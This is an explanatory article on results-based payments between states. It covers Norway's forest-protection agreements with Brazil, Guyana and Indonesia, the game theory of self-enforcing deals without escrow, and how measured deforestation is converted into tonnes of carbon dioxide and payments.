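# Results-based payments between states: paying for verified performance without escrow

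## What is a results-based payment between states?

A results-based payment is money that one party owes or gives another only after the parties have measured an agreed result and had the measurement checked. Governments sometimes use the method at home, for example by paying a clinic for each patient it cures. The method is rarer between states, and the best-documented cases concern tropical forest. From 2008, Norway made agreements with Brazil, Guyana and Indonesia to pay them for limiting deforestation.

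In a recent case, Brazil first cut deforestation in the Amazon by 70 percent over four years. *Norway provides NOK 600 Million to Brazil for historic low deforestation* (2026), from the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment, called this the lowest level since measurements began. On 9 November 2026, at the start of the United Nations climate conference in Antalya, Norway announced 350 million reais (600 million Norwegian kroner) for the Amazon Fund, through which Brazil receives foreign money for forest protection. The transfer still depended on a final check of Brazil's figures, due by the end of the year, according to *Noruega anuncia R$ 350 milhões para o Fundo Amazônia* (2026) in the newspaper Estado de Minas.

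Norway pays for restraint. Restraint means not doing something one could do, such as clearing forest or training an artificial intelligence (AI) system above an agreed size. It is harder to buy than a bridge, which an engineer can inspect when it is finished, because measuring how much forest a country refrained from clearing requires an estimate of how much it would otherwise have cleared.

### Three other ways to transfer money

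With an unconditional grant, the payer sends money without requiring the recipient to meet any condition. The recipient can spend the money as it likes, and the payer bears the whole risk that it achieves nothing.

Donors more often tie aid to agreed policies or spending. Norway put NOK 1 billion for 2026 into the Ukraine Facility, the European Union's instrument for non-military support. According to Finance.ua's *Норвегія виділила 1 млрд крон для Ukraine Facility*, the money depends on Ukraine's progress with reforms that it agreed with the EU. Under such an arrangement, a government can earn money by passing an anti-corruption law even if corruption doesn't fall, whereas a strictly results-based payment would be made only if it did. Some payments combine the two approaches. Norway paid Guyana partly for low deforestation and partly for better forest governance, and the governance part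 closely resembles policy aid.

In escrow, a third party holds the money and releases it once the recipient has met an agreed condition, as when an agent holds a house buyer's deposit until the sale goes through. A results-based payment can use the same condition, but the payer keeps the money while the recipient does its part. Norway paid Guyana in arrears, meaning after the period in which Guyana achieved the result; the Norwegian Ministry of the Environment's *Guyana* describes payments for results "achieved the previous year". Until it paid, Norway kept the money in its treasury. Norway therefore ran little risk of paying for nothing, but Guyana ran the risk that Norway would change its mind, run short of money or dispute the results.

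A trustee is a body that holds and pays out money under rules agreed by others. The World Bank is the trustee of Guyana's fund rather than an escrow agent, because it received the money only after verification. The World Bank's *Guyana REDD-Plus Investment Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* describes the money as performance-based payments based on an independent check of Guyana's deforestation rate. The trustee could reassure Norway about how Guyana spent money it had already earned, but could not help Guyana if Norway declined to pay.

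### Why no court stands behind the promise

A company that isn't paid for its work can sue, and if it wins, the court can order the seizure of the debtor's property. States usually can't do this to each other. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and it can't enforce its own judgments. In 1986 it held that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for mining its harbours and backing armed rebels. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid. National courts generally refuse to seize a foreign government's public property, under the rule of state immunity. A state can choose to waive its immunity in a commercial contract or agree in advance to arbitration, but even then it can make collection slow and expensive.

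Norway and its forest partners did not choose a treaty. In their *Memorandum of Understanding* of 2009, the governments of Guyana and Norway call themselves "Participants" rather than "Parties", the usual term in a treaty. They record an "understanding" and an "intention" to set up a fund, and the memorandum has no clause on courts or disputes. They also say they are ready to revise the details as they learn more.

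This form was a choice, since Norway supports binding contracts elsewhere. In November 2026 Indonesia's state electricity company PLN signed one with the Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI), an intergovernmental organisation, with support from a Norwegian government fund. According to *Indonesia, Norway strike carbon credit deal at COP31* (The Jakarta Post, 2026), the contract covers up to 12 million tonnes of emission reductions from solar power by 2038. Here Norway is buying carbon credits, which it can own.

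When no court will enforce an agreement, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would lose that party more in future gains than it would bring now. Each party weighs those future gains by its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain today. A government that values 100 dollars next year at 90 dollars now has a discount factor of 0.9. Any chance that the agreement will end, for example after an election, lowers the discount factor.

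### Where REDD+ came from

REDD+ is the United Nations framework for rewarding developing countries that reduce emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. It grew out of a gap in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which let rich countries earn credits by paying for projects in poorer ones. Planting new trees qualified, but protecting existing forests did not, partly because of concern that loggers kept out of one forest might move to another, a problem known as leakage.

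In 2005, at the climate talks in Montreal, Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica proposed that developing countries be rewarded for reducing deforestation. One objection was leakage, where loggers move elsewhere instead of stopping. Measuring deforestation across a whole country, an idea that gained ground in the talks, partly solves this because the total still includes loggers who move to another province, though not those who cross a border.

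At the Bali conference of December 2007, governments agreed to take up the subject in negotiations for a new climate agreement. The scope later grew to include conservation, sustainable management of forests and growth in the carbon they hold, which are the "plus" in REDD+. Detailed rules took another six years. *Options for Enhancing REDD+ Collaboration in the Context of Article 6* (Streck, Howard and Rajão, 2017) describes the result, the Warsaw Framework of 2013. Norway's forest initiative commissioned the study, which matters more for its advice than for its description of the rules. To qualify for payment, a forest country must establish a reference level, measure its emissions against it, report them and submit to verification. The framework does not transfer the emission reductions, so a paying country cannot count them towards its own climate target.

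Few governments paid on those terms. According to CIFOR, a forestry research centre, the original idea was a market in which industrialised countries would buy credits from forest countries. That market did not materialise. The European Union kept forest credits out of its emissions trading system, and in 2010 the United States Senate dropped a bill that might have created large demand for them. Donors funded the payments instead, and Norway was the one with both the money and the willingness to pay. At Bali its prime minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had promised up to NOK 3 billion a year for forests, and the government set up Norway's International Climate and Forest Initiative (NICFI) to spend it.

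Norway thus signed its first agreements before there were any international rules to apply. In their memorandum, Norway and Guyana hoped to offer the world a "replicable model", and they agreed to reassess their terms once the United Nations had settled how to set reference levels. The arrangement was meant to be temporary, but to a large extent it became the system. Other payers include Germany, a World Bank carbon fund and the Green Climate Fund, which approved US$103.8 million for Indonesia in 2020. But Norway accounts for most of the Amazon Fund, the largest account it pays into. Including its latest announced donation, its share is R$4.1 billion out of R$5.64 billion, or 73 percent, based on the figures in iG's *Noruega anuncia doação de R$ 350 milhões ao Brasil na COP31* (2026).

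### Why forest loss becomes tonnes of carbon dioxide

Dry wood is roughly half carbon by weight. When it burns or rots, the carbon combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a carbon dioxide molecule has a mass of 44, so each tonne of carbon becomes 44/12, or about 3.67, tonnes of carbon dioxide. Clearing a hectare of forest that holds 100 tonnes of carbon releases up to 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

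Counting tonnes has practical advantages over counting hectares. A hectare of dense rainforest holds far more carbon than a hectare of dry woodland, and a forest that loggers have thinned still covers the same area on a map. A finance ministry can also use tonnes to compare forests with solar panels or cement works. For this, officials use "carbon dioxide equivalent", which includes other gases, such as methane, weighted by how much they warm the planet.

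Satellites detect cleared land, but the carbon on that land has to be estimated from sample plots and averages. In the latest Brazilian figures, iG reports a 41.8 percent fall in deforestation between August 2025 and July 2026, but gives a range of 100 to 140 million tonnes for the avoided emissions.

### The six parts of a deal

Every results-based payment between states has six parts: the result the parties measure, the baseline, the price, the verifier, the payer's budget, and the account that receives the money. Guyana's agreement illustrates each part.

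Norway and Guyana measured the share of forest lost each year and Guyana's progress in governing its forests. The baseline, which United Nations documents call a reference level, is the level of deforestation or emissions against which the parties count a result. *Guyana's Forest Preservation Agreement* (Center for Global Development, 2018) puts Guyana's baseline at a loss of 0.275 percent of its forest a year. Actual loss in 2014 was 0.065 percent, less than a quarter of the baseline. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the payment, which in this case is the part of the gap due to the agreement. A deal can measure forest loss accurately and pay exactly what the formula yields even if very little of the result is additional.

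The price was 5 dollars for each tonne of emissions avoided. Prices vary widely between deals. In 2020 Norway approved 56 million dollars for Indonesia for 17 million tonnes, or about 3.30 dollars a tonne, while the solar contract of 2026 values its tonnes at 20 to 40 dollars. The comparison is rough because solar power and forests have different costs. The solar buyer also gets a credit to use, which the payer for forests does not.

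Verification is a check, by someone other than the party reporting, that a reported result is correct. The Guyana Forestry Commission reported the deforestation figures, and Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian certification company, verified them. Governance checks were looser. The environmental group Rainforest Alliance did the early ones, but by 2015 the Norwegian government was publishing its own assessment of Guyana's progress. This still meets the definition, although Norway, as the payer, had an interest in the result.

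How much a state pays can depend more on its budget than on the tonnes of emissions avoided. Norway's agreement with Guyana continued past its original end date of 2015 only with the Norwegian minister's annual approval. The blog REDD-Monitor, a persistent critic of REDD+, reported that Norwegian parliamentary rules held back payments into Guyana's fund until the fund had released a significant portion of what it already had. The budget matters even more in Brazil. The Brazilian development bank BNDES, which manages the Amazon Fund, puts avoided emissions since 2023 at about 1.2 billion tonnes, which would cost 6 billion dollars at Guyana's 5 dollars a tonne. Over the same period, Norway announced 50 million dollars in December 2023 (newsinenglish.no, *Norway renews rainforest support in the Amazon*, 2023), NOK 670 million in 2024 (Norwegian Office of the Prime Minister, *Norway to provide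 NOK 670 million to Brazil following reduction in deforestation*, 2024), and the NOK 600 million of 2026. Together these come to about 3 percent of the 6 billion, so they reward the result but pay for only a small part of it.

Who controls the spending depends on which account receives the money. Guyana's money went to a fund with the World Bank as trustee, and projects had to meet the standards of the international bodies that carried them out. Brazil's goes to BNDES, a bank owned by the Brazilian government, under guidelines from a committee of federal officials, state officials and civil society, and donors do not pick the projects.

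### Norway's three agreements

| Partner | Year | Sum promised | Paid to date | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2008 | Up to US$1 billion | About R$3.8 billion | Active; a further NOK 600 million awaits final verification |
| Guyana | 2009 | Up to US$250 million | About US$194 million | Ended; final payment in December 2019 |
| Indonesia | 2010 | Up to US$1 billion | US$216 million, by Indonesia's account | Original letter ended in 2021; payments continue under a new arrangement, with US$100 million more announced |

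The Brazilian total is in reais because the Amazon Fund reports it that way. NICFI reports NOK 8.3 billion for 2009 to 2018 alone. In September 2015, The Nordic Page ran the headline *Norway Pays One Billion Dollar to Brazil for Reduced Deforestation* (2015), so Norway seems to have met its original promise roughly on time. For Indonesia, JPNN's *Kemitraan Indonesia–Norwegia Tunjukkan Model Baru Diplomasi Iklim Berbasis Kinerja* (2026) gives the terms of the 2010 letter. The later sums come from an Indonesian presidential envoy quoted in JPNN's *Indonesia & Norwegia Umumkan Kontribusi Berbasis Hasil Tahap Kelima di COP31 Antalya*.

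Sources disagree on how much Norway paid Guyana. The World Bank's accounts show US$113.72 million received, and Norway sent roughly US$80 million more to the Inter-American Development Bank for a hydropower project, for a total of about US$194 million. GGGI gives more than US$220 million. Exchange rates may explain much of the difference. The Norwegian Ministry of the Environment's *Norway's REDD+ Disbursement* lists NOK 970 million for results up to 2012, and Stabroek News, in *Norway completes $9.1b final payment under forest accord* (2019), reported a last instalment of NOK 393.4 million. Together these come to about NOK 1.36 billion, or 91 percent of the maximum of NOK 1.5 billion. The share is 78 percent when measured in dollars, because the krone had weakened in the meantime. Guyana therefore carried the exchange-rate risk along with the other risks.

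## Why would either state keep its side without escrow?

An invented example shows when an agreement between two states can enforce itself. Each year, a recipient state can leave a forest standing, which costs it c in income it could have earned by clearing. The payer state values that year of restraint at b and pays p for it. Both states have discount factor δ, and each can see whether the other kept its side. The agreement has no planned end date, but if either state breaks it, it ends and neither gets anything more from it.

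The threat of losing the deal is stronger when the future gains are worth more today. With a discount factor of δ, a gain of g every year, starting next year, is worth δg + δ²g + δ³g + … = δg/(1 − δ) today. This is four times g when δ is 0.8, but only g when δ is 0.5.

### Who can gain by cheating

Under payment in arrears, the recipient moves first. It bears the cost c during the year and collects p at the end, so if it trusts the payer, restraint is worthwhile as long as p is at least c. The payer then has a bill for something it has already received. If it refuses to pay, it saves p but loses a gain of b − p in every later year. It therefore pays only if

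p ≤ δ(b − p)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives p − δp ≤ δb − δp, which simplifies to p ≤ δb. The deal holds if c ≤ p ≤ δb.

Under payment in advance, the recipient already has the money when it decides whether to clear. If it clears, it saves c this year but loses a gain of p − c in every later year. It therefore leaves the forest alone only if c ≤ δ(p − c)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to p ≥ c/δ. The payer pays only if p ≤ b, so the deal holds if c/δ ≤ p ≤ b.

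With escrow, the payer deposits p at the start of the year, and the recipient gets the money if and only if it performs. The payer needs p ≤ b and the recipient needs p ≥ c, so the deal holds if c ≤ p ≤ b. This condition doesn't include δ because neither state relies on the other's future conduct.

Suppose that b is 100 and c is 60:

| Timing | Who could gain by cheating | Condition | Prices that work at δ = 0.8 | Prices that work at δ = 0.5 |
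|---|---|---|---|---|
| In arrears | Payer | c ≤ p ≤ δb | 60 to 80 | None: at least 60 but at most 50 |
| In advance | Recipient | c/δ ≤ p ≤ b | 75 to 100 | None: at least 120 but at most 100 |
| Escrow | Neither | c ≤ p ≤ b | 60 to 100 | 60 to 100 |

Changing the payment date changes who can cheat and what the price is, but not which deals are possible. With payment in arrears, a workable price exists only if c ≤ δb. With payment in advance, one exists only if c/δ ≤ b. Both conditions require δ to be at least c/b, which is 0.6 here.

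Splitting the payment doesn't help either. If the payer hands over part of p at the start and owes the rest, r, at the end, it can gain r by defaulting. The recipient can gain c − r by clearing, since it saves c but forfeits r. These two temptations add up to c however the parties divide the money. The deal can hold only if the joint gain from all later years, δ(b − c)/(1 − δ), is at least c, which is 60 here. The joint gain is 160 with δ at 0.8, but only 40 with δ at 0.5, so in that case no payment schedule can make the deal hold. Only escrow widens the set of possible deals, because it removes both temptations.

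The party with the opportunity to cheat must also keep a share of the gains. If payment comes after the results, the payer must keep at least 20 of its 100, or it has too little to lose. If payment comes first, the recipient must earn at least 15 above its cost. A low price, such as the 5 dollars a tonne that Norway paid Guyana, therefore makes a payer's promise easier to believe, as long as it still covers the cost of restraint.

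### What a change of government does to the discount factor

Suppose δ would be 0.9 if the deal were certain to continue. If an incoming government might end the deal in any given year, δ is 0.9 times the chance that the deal survives the year. An annual risk of one in nine lowers δ to 0.8. A risk of one in three lowers it to 0.6, the lowest value at which the example works, and a risk of 44 percent lowers it to 0.5. The risk has this effect whichever state's government might change. If the payer expects the recipient's next government to start clearing, it has less reason to pay the current bill.

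Elections also concentrate the risk in particular years. Suppose one takes place every four years, with an even chance that the winner ends the deal. Averaged over the term, δ is about 0.76, which would support a payment in arrears of up to 76. But just before the vote, the payer will pay at most about 70, because it has an even chance of losing its future gains. If the agreed price is 75, the recipient can foresee that it won't be paid in the election year and will not conserve that year. The payer then has no reason to pay the year before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier year. A price of 65 would avoid this. Norway and Brazil had a break of this kind in 2019, after Brazil changed government.

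### Why a buyer might wait

The example relies on the threat that one unpaid bill ends the deal. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, by the economist Bård Harstad (2013), gives reasons to doubt such threats. When a buyer fails to pay, the forest is still standing, and both sides would do better to postpone the deadline than to carry out the punishment. If the parties will carry out any threat, many outcomes are possible, including some in which the forest always survives. Harstad excluded those and considered only outcomes that the parties would not want to renegotiate.

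In each period of Harstad's model, a buyer decides whether to buy a forest outright. If it doesn't, the seller decides whether to clear the forest. The game repeats until the buyer buys or the seller clears. Harstad calls the forest a "conservation good". Its buyer is content with things as they are and only wants to stop the seller from clearing it later, whereas a car buyer wants to drive the car and so loses by waiting.

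If the seller were sure that the buyer would soon pay, it would leave the trees standing and wait for the money. But then the forest would be safe for now, and the buyer would have no reason to pay. If the seller were sure that the buyer would never pay, it would clear the forest at once, and a buyer who knew this would hurry to pay. So neither can be certain of what the other will do. In equilibrium, the buyer pays each period with a probability just high enough to make the seller indifferent between clearing and waiting, and the seller clears with a probability just high enough to make the buyer indifferent between paying and waiting.

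Let P be the price of the forest, C what the seller gets from clearing it, and E what the buyer loses if that happens, all as lump sums covering the whole future. If guarding the forest costs nothing and P is above C/δ, the probabilities in each period are

chance of buying = C/(P − C) × (1 − δ)/δ

chance of clearing = (1 − δ)P/(E − δP).

If C is 60, E is 100 and δ is 0.9, they come out as follows:

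| Price | Chance that the buyer buys, per period | Chance that the seller clears, if the buyer hasn't bought | Chance that the forest is saved in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 67% | 19% | 91% |
| 80 | 33% | 29% | 64% |
| 90 | 22% | 47% | 38% |

Any price between 60 and 100 would leave both sides better off than clearing, but the seller may still clear the forest, and a higher price makes that more likely. A seller expecting 90 will wait even if a sale is unlikely, and a buyer facing that price will pay only if the danger of clearing is greater. If the owner can clear the forest piece by piece, Harstad reads the probabilities as shares of the remaining trees, so the model describes gradual decline.

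Conservation also does little for the seller, whose expected gain is C/δ, or about 67 here, whatever the price. The seller gains nothing by making the forest more valuable to the buyer, for example by protecting rare species, because the buyer is then less likely to pay. But it gains a good deal by raising the value of clearing, for example by building logging roads.

Harstad recounts that villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed with the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, to protect bottlenose dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. The villagers received little of the money and killed as many as 900 dolphins.

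The result depends on two assumptions, which Harstad calls "both strong and crucial". The price must exceed what the seller would get by clearing, and the buyer must be free to refuse to negotiate. If the seller could force the buyer to negotiate, they would reach a deal at once. The second assumption is realistic for states, since nobody can force a donor to open talks. The first is less likely to hold, as the Brazilian figures below suggest.

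### Why more buyers can make things worse

In the version of the model where all buyers are alike, the seller clears the forest faster when more countries value it, even though there is more reason to save it. Each buyer hopes that another will pay, so it will pay only if the danger of clearing is greater, and in equilibrium the danger is greater. The rate at which somebody pays doesn't change. With the numbers above and a price of 80, clearing is 2.5 times as fast with two buyers as with one, and 3.7 times as fast with ten.

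Buyers who act together avoid this, which is an argument for joint funds. The equilibrium with many active buyers is also unstable. If one buyer becomes slightly more willing to pay, the others stop paying altogether and it bears the whole cost. Norway's position among the donors looks like this, but it is weak evidence for the theory because two versions of the same paper make conflicting predictions about who pays. The first version of *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2011) predicted that the most likely payer would be a country that valued conservation relatively little, and cited Norway as consistent with that. In the 2013 version, the only country that leases is the one that values conservation most.

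### When leasing beats buying

A buyer can also lease conservation, paying the owner to leave the forest alone for a limited time. Harstad classifies REDD+ contracts as leases because they pay for each year's avoided deforestation. Leasing has the same flaw as buying. Unlike a purchase, it also lets the standoff begin again whenever a lease expires, so in the model a forest that buyers lease but never purchase is eventually cleared.

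Under a lease, the owner keeps guarding the forest so that it can lease it again. A foreign buyer would have to protect the forest from illegal loggers and from a government that might take the land back. Leasing is better when that protection would cost the buyer a lot. Longer leases also help, because the forest is at risk less often. In the example, a ten-year lease beats a purchase at 80 if guarding the forest would cost the buyer more than about 11 over all future years. For a twenty-year lease, the threshold is about 3.

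The 2013 paper adds that leasing suits forests with a low conservation value. The published version, *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad 2016), drops that condition and keeps two others, a high value of clearing and a high cost of protection for the buyer. Governments buy land for parks at home and pay annually for forests abroad, which fits the theory. But few governments would sell a foreign state a tenth of their territory at any price, so the same pattern would appear even if the theory were wrong.

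### A forest contract that enforces itself

*Addressing Additionality in REDD Contracts when Formal Enforcement is Absent* (Cordero Salas, Roe and Sohngen, 2012) studies a deal much closer to the example at the start of this section. A buyer and a landholder trade every year. Both can see how much forest is left, but proving it to a court would be too expensive. The buyer can offer a base payment, which the landholder keeps whatever happens, and promise a bonus for conserving, which no court will enforce.

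The buyer's cheapest contract has no base payment and pays the landholder everything at the end of the year. Payment in advance is possible whenever payment in arrears is, but it gives the landholder more of the gains, because the buyer must offer at least 75 to keep the landholder honest, compared with as little as 60 in arrears. Cordero Salas and colleagues let the buyer set the terms, so the buyer chooses to pay in arrears. They also assume that the landholder doesn't need cash up front, because the cost of conservation is mostly income forgone. This is less true of a government that has to hire forest rangers before it can reduce illegal clearing.

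The contract holds if the discount factor is at least

(c + u)/(b − π),

where u is the profit that the landholder could make outside the deal and π is what the buyer could gain from other sources of carbon credits. If both are zero, this is c/b, the same 0.6 as before. Alternatives make the deal harder to sustain. If the buyer could gain 20 a year by buying credits elsewhere, the minimum rises to 60/80, or 0.75. If the landholder could also earn 10 elsewhere, it rises to 70/80, or about 0.88, and a deal that was comfortable at 0.8 fails.

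The buyer usually doesn't know what conservation costs the landholder, although we have assumed so far that it does. Suppose one kind of landholder has good farmland and gives up a lot by leaving it under forest, while another has poor land, would have kept much of its forest anyway, and gives up little. If the buyer offers a generous contract to the first, the second can take it by claiming to be like the first. To prevent this, the buyer has to pay the second extra for the contract meant for it. Economists call this extra payment an information rent.

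The rent adds to the buyer's costs and also makes its promise less credible, because a larger bonus is more tempting to withhold. In the example, a rent of 15 raises the minimum discount factor from 0.6 to 75/115, or about 0.65. If the future gains are large enough, the buyer can still get the ideal amount of forest from both landholders. If they are smaller, a contract can still work by requiring less forest, and if they are very small, no contract works. Cordero Salas and colleagues point out that governments may be easier to assess than farmers, since their past forest policies are public. But past policy is a weaker guide to what a newly elected government would do without the payment.

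Cordero Salas and colleagues also disagree with Harstad about renegotiation, arguing that it isn't a problem because a cleared forest takes so long to regrow that there is nothing left to trade. This is persuasive if the landholder cheated. But if the buyer cheated by not paying, the trees remain until the landholder decides to clear them, and until then both sides would gain from renegotiating, which is Harstad's objection. When payment is in arrears, the buyer is the one with the opportunity to cheat, so Harstad's objection seems more serious.

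### Which level of government to pay

A donor can sign with a national government or with its provinces. Harstad and Mideksa (2015) report in *Conservation Contracts and Political Regimes* that Norway signed its large agreements with national governments and declined a contract with Madre de Dios, a region of Peru. They asked when that choice is right.

In Harstad and Mideksa's model, several districts sell timber or crops into one market, so when one district clears less forest, supply falls and the price rises. The effect on its neighbours depends on why they lose forest. A district they call strong clears its own forest to sell the produce, so it gains from the higher price when a neighbour conserves. A weak district earns little from the trade and is mainly trying to keep illegal loggers out. The higher price attracts more loggers, so the district loses when a neighbour conserves.

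A national government takes these side effects into account, while a single district ignores what it does to the others. If districts are strong, the national government counts the benefits of conservation that spread between them and will accept a smaller payment, so the donor should deal with the capital. If districts are weak, the national government counts the harm that spreads between them and demands more, so the donor pays less by dealing with each district separately. The same reasoning may explain why decentralisation coincided with more logging in Indonesia and less in parts of the Himalayas.

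The arrangement that costs the donor less also pays the districts less, so the two sides want opposite arrangements. Strong districts may therefore respond to the prospect of foreign money by taking power away from the central government. In Harstad and Mideksa's example with two districts, the outcome depends on the ratio of what a district gains when its neighbour conserves to what the donor loses from clearing. When that ratio is between about 2.7 and 5.5, the donor causes the districts to split up, and they clear more forest than they would have without the donor. Harstad and Mideksa advise donors to build a reputation for dealing only with levels of government named in advance.

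That case is possible in a model, but Harstad and Mideksa cite no country where it has happened. In practice, provinces can rarely rewrite a constitution to suit a donor. The lesson about the reason for deforestation is more useful, because a donor can investigate that reason before it signs.

### Assumptions that real agreements break

Most of this theory assumes that the donor will pay when the bill comes due, which is when payment is most in doubt. Harstad and Mideksa assume that the donor pays what the contract says. *Conservation Contracts for Exhaustible Resources* (Framstad and Harstad 2016) assumes that the payer will honour this period's contract but can't commit to later ones. Norway's partners couldn't rely even on that, because Norway paid in arrears and could refuse to pay for the current period.

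The models also assume that both sides see exactly what happened. Real parties rely on estimates, such as Brazil's range for its avoided emissions, and a payer who prefers the low end may be careful or may be looking for a way out. If every dispute ended the deal, honest disagreements would destroy good agreements, but if none did, a reluctant payer could dispute every bill. An outside verifier reduces this problem because, once it has confirmed the figure, a payer who withholds the money appears to be refusing to pay rather than questioning the result. Escrow would go further and take the decision away from the payer, as prefunded schemes try to do.

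Another assumption is that the price covers the cost of restraint. At Guyana's price, Norway's recent payments to Brazil cover only a few percent of the avoided tonnes. If restraint had cost Brazil several dollars a tonne, no discount factor would have made the deal worthwhile. Brazil cut deforestation anyway, so its government probably had its own reasons, and its net cost may have been close to zero or even negative. In that case the deal is easy to keep, but much of the reduction may have happened without the payments.

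Real agreements also end, and the models don't explain well why a payer would make the last payment. A payer that knows which bill is the last has no future gains to protect and should refuse to pay it. The recipient can foresee this and has no reason to perform in the final period, which removes the payer's reason to pay the bill before that, and so on back to the start. Yet Norway made its last payment to Guyana in December 2019. It probably cared about its standing with Brazil, Indonesia and other forest countries, as well as with its own voters. A payer with several partners has more to lose from one default than the two-party models allow, and more than a state making a single deal.

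Finally, a breach seldom ends a relationship for good, and Norway went on paying Indonesia after their original letter ended. Harstad's doubts about permanent punishment therefore look justified, but punishment doesn't have to be permanent to work. With δ at 0.8 and a price of 70, a payer that defaults saves 70 and loses 30 for each year the deal is suspended. After discounting, a one-year suspension costs it 24, far too little to deter default, while a four-year suspension costs it about 71, just enough.

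## How does a measured result become a sum of money?

To work out what a year of restraint was worth, officials use a formula for forests:

payment = (baseline − clearing) × carbon per hectare × 44/12 × (1 − deductions) × price per tonne

Satellite images supply the figure for forest clearing. People estimate or negotiate everything else, and the payer may choose to pay for fewer tonnes than the formula allows.

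### Measuring the clearing

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research, INPE, has surveyed the Amazon every year since 1988 under a programme called PRODES. The survey year runs from 1 August to 31 July, so "2010" means the twelve months to July 2010. INPE's *A taxa consolidada de desmatamento para os nove estados da Amazônia Legal* (2025) explains the method. Analysts look for places where the original forest has gone completely, either because someone clear-cut it or because repeated damage removed the whole canopy. Forest that loggers have only thinned doesn't count. Analysts now map clearings as small as one hectare, but to stay consistent with older surveys they include only those above 6.25 hectares in the total. The baseline also leaves out the smaller clearings, so the omission favours Brazil only if clearing shifts towards smaller patches.

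Cloud is a bigger problem. Between 2000 and 2023, it kept INPE from observing an average of about 277,000 km² a year, an area larger than the United Kingdom, and 2010 was one of the worst years. For 2024, INPE added radar, which works through cloud, and left no gaps in its priority regions.

INPE publishes an estimate of Amazon deforestation each autumn and a final figure months later. For 2024 the estimate was 6,288 km² and the final figure was 6,518 km², or 3.7 percent more. The extra 230 km² would reduce Brazil's result by about 11 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, using the carbon estimate that the Amazon Fund applied to 2011–2015. At 5 dollars a tonne that is about 56 million dollars, so a payer has good reason to wait for the final figure.

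### Brazil's result for 2010

The UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, publishes the figures behind Norway's payments to the Amazon Fund. For 2010 the baseline was 19,625 km², the average yearly clearing between 1996 and 2005, and PRODES recorded 7,000 km². The calculation is:

- 19,625 − 7,000 = 12,625 km², or 1,262,500 hectares
- 1,262,500 hectares × 100 tonnes of carbon = 126.25 million tonnes of carbon
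- 126.25 million × 44/12 = 462.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide
- 462.9 million × 5 dollars = about 2.3 billion dollars

The price is the one given in Pick-upau's *Fall in deforestation enhances the donation of resources to the Amazon Fund*, by a Brazilian environmental group. Norway paid for 33.4 million tonnes, or 7 percent of the result, which comes to about 167 million dollars. Later years followed the same pattern:

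| Year | Cleared (km²) | Result (million tonnes) | Paid for (million tonnes) | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7,000 | 462.9 | 33.4 | 7.2% |
| 2011 | 6,418 | 490.2 | 33.4 | 6.8% |
| 2012 | 4,571 | 580.2 | 32.7 | 5.6% |
| 2013 | 5,891 | 516.1 | 24.7 | 4.8% |
| 2014 | 5,012 | 558.8 | 24.0 | 4.3% |
| 2015 | 6,207 | 500.8 | 19.6 | 3.9% |

The two columns of tonnes do not move together, as they would if the result had set the payment. Norway paid for exactly 33,363,022 tonnes in both 2010 and 2011, although the results differed by 27 million tonnes. It paid for slightly less in 2012, which had the best result of the decade, and for 2014 it paid for exactly 24,000,000 tonnes, or 120 million dollars. Norway probably decided how much to send and then divided by the price of 5 dollars a tonne to get the number of tonnes. Over the ten years to 2015, Brazil's results came to 4.3 billion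 tonnes and Norway paid for 220 million of them. At 5 dollars a tonne, that comes to 1.1 billion dollars, close to the 1 billion Norway had promised in 2008.

Under the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 6.527* (2008), as amended in 2023, Brazil's environment ministry sets an upper limit on each year's donations to the Amazon Fund, based on the emission reduction and a value per tonne. BNDES, the bank that runs the fund, then gives each donor a diploma stating the sum donated and its equivalent in tonnes. The donor can't transfer the diploma, which carries no credits or other rights. A larger emission reduction therefore raises the limit on what Brazil may collect, but no donor has to give more.

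A somewhat worse result would therefore have cost Brazil little or nothing. If clearing had reached 8,000 km² in 2010, the result would still have been 426 million tonnes, nearly thirteen times what Norway paid for. Norway might have responded by sending less, but the tonnage would have been enough to justify the full payment.

The carbon estimate matters as much as the area. For results from 2011, the fund lowered the baseline to 16,531 km² and raised its estimate of the carbon in a hectare from 100 to 132.3 tonnes. The new estimate put the 2011 result 6 percent above that of 2010, whereas the old one would have put it at about 371 million tonnes, 20 percent below. Such a revision would matter a great deal to a recipient whose payment was strictly tied to the measured result, but Norway bought the same number of tonnes either way.

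### Indonesia's first payment

Indonesia's environment ministry uses a separate carbon figure for each type of forest in each region. *Indonesia* (2020), a report by AENOR, the Spanish certification company that verified Indonesia's first result, lists these figures. A hectare of undisturbed dryland forest in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, counts as 464.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a hectare of disturbed swamp forest in Sulawesi as 221.3. Unlike Brazil, Indonesia also counts forest that loggers or fires have damaged. For each hectare of undisturbed dryland forest in Kalimantan that becomes disturbed, the ministry records the difference between the figures for the two types, 114 tonnes.

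For the year from July 2016 to June 2017, the calculation is:

- Baseline: 277.9 million tonnes a year, the average of the previous ten years (236.9 from clearing and 41.0 from damage)
- Emissions in 2016/17: 260.6 million tonnes
- Reduction: 17.3 million tonnes
- After a 35 percent deduction: 11.2 million tonnes
- At 5 dollars a tonne: 56 million dollars

Half of the reduction came from less damage to forests, which Brazil's method would have left out.

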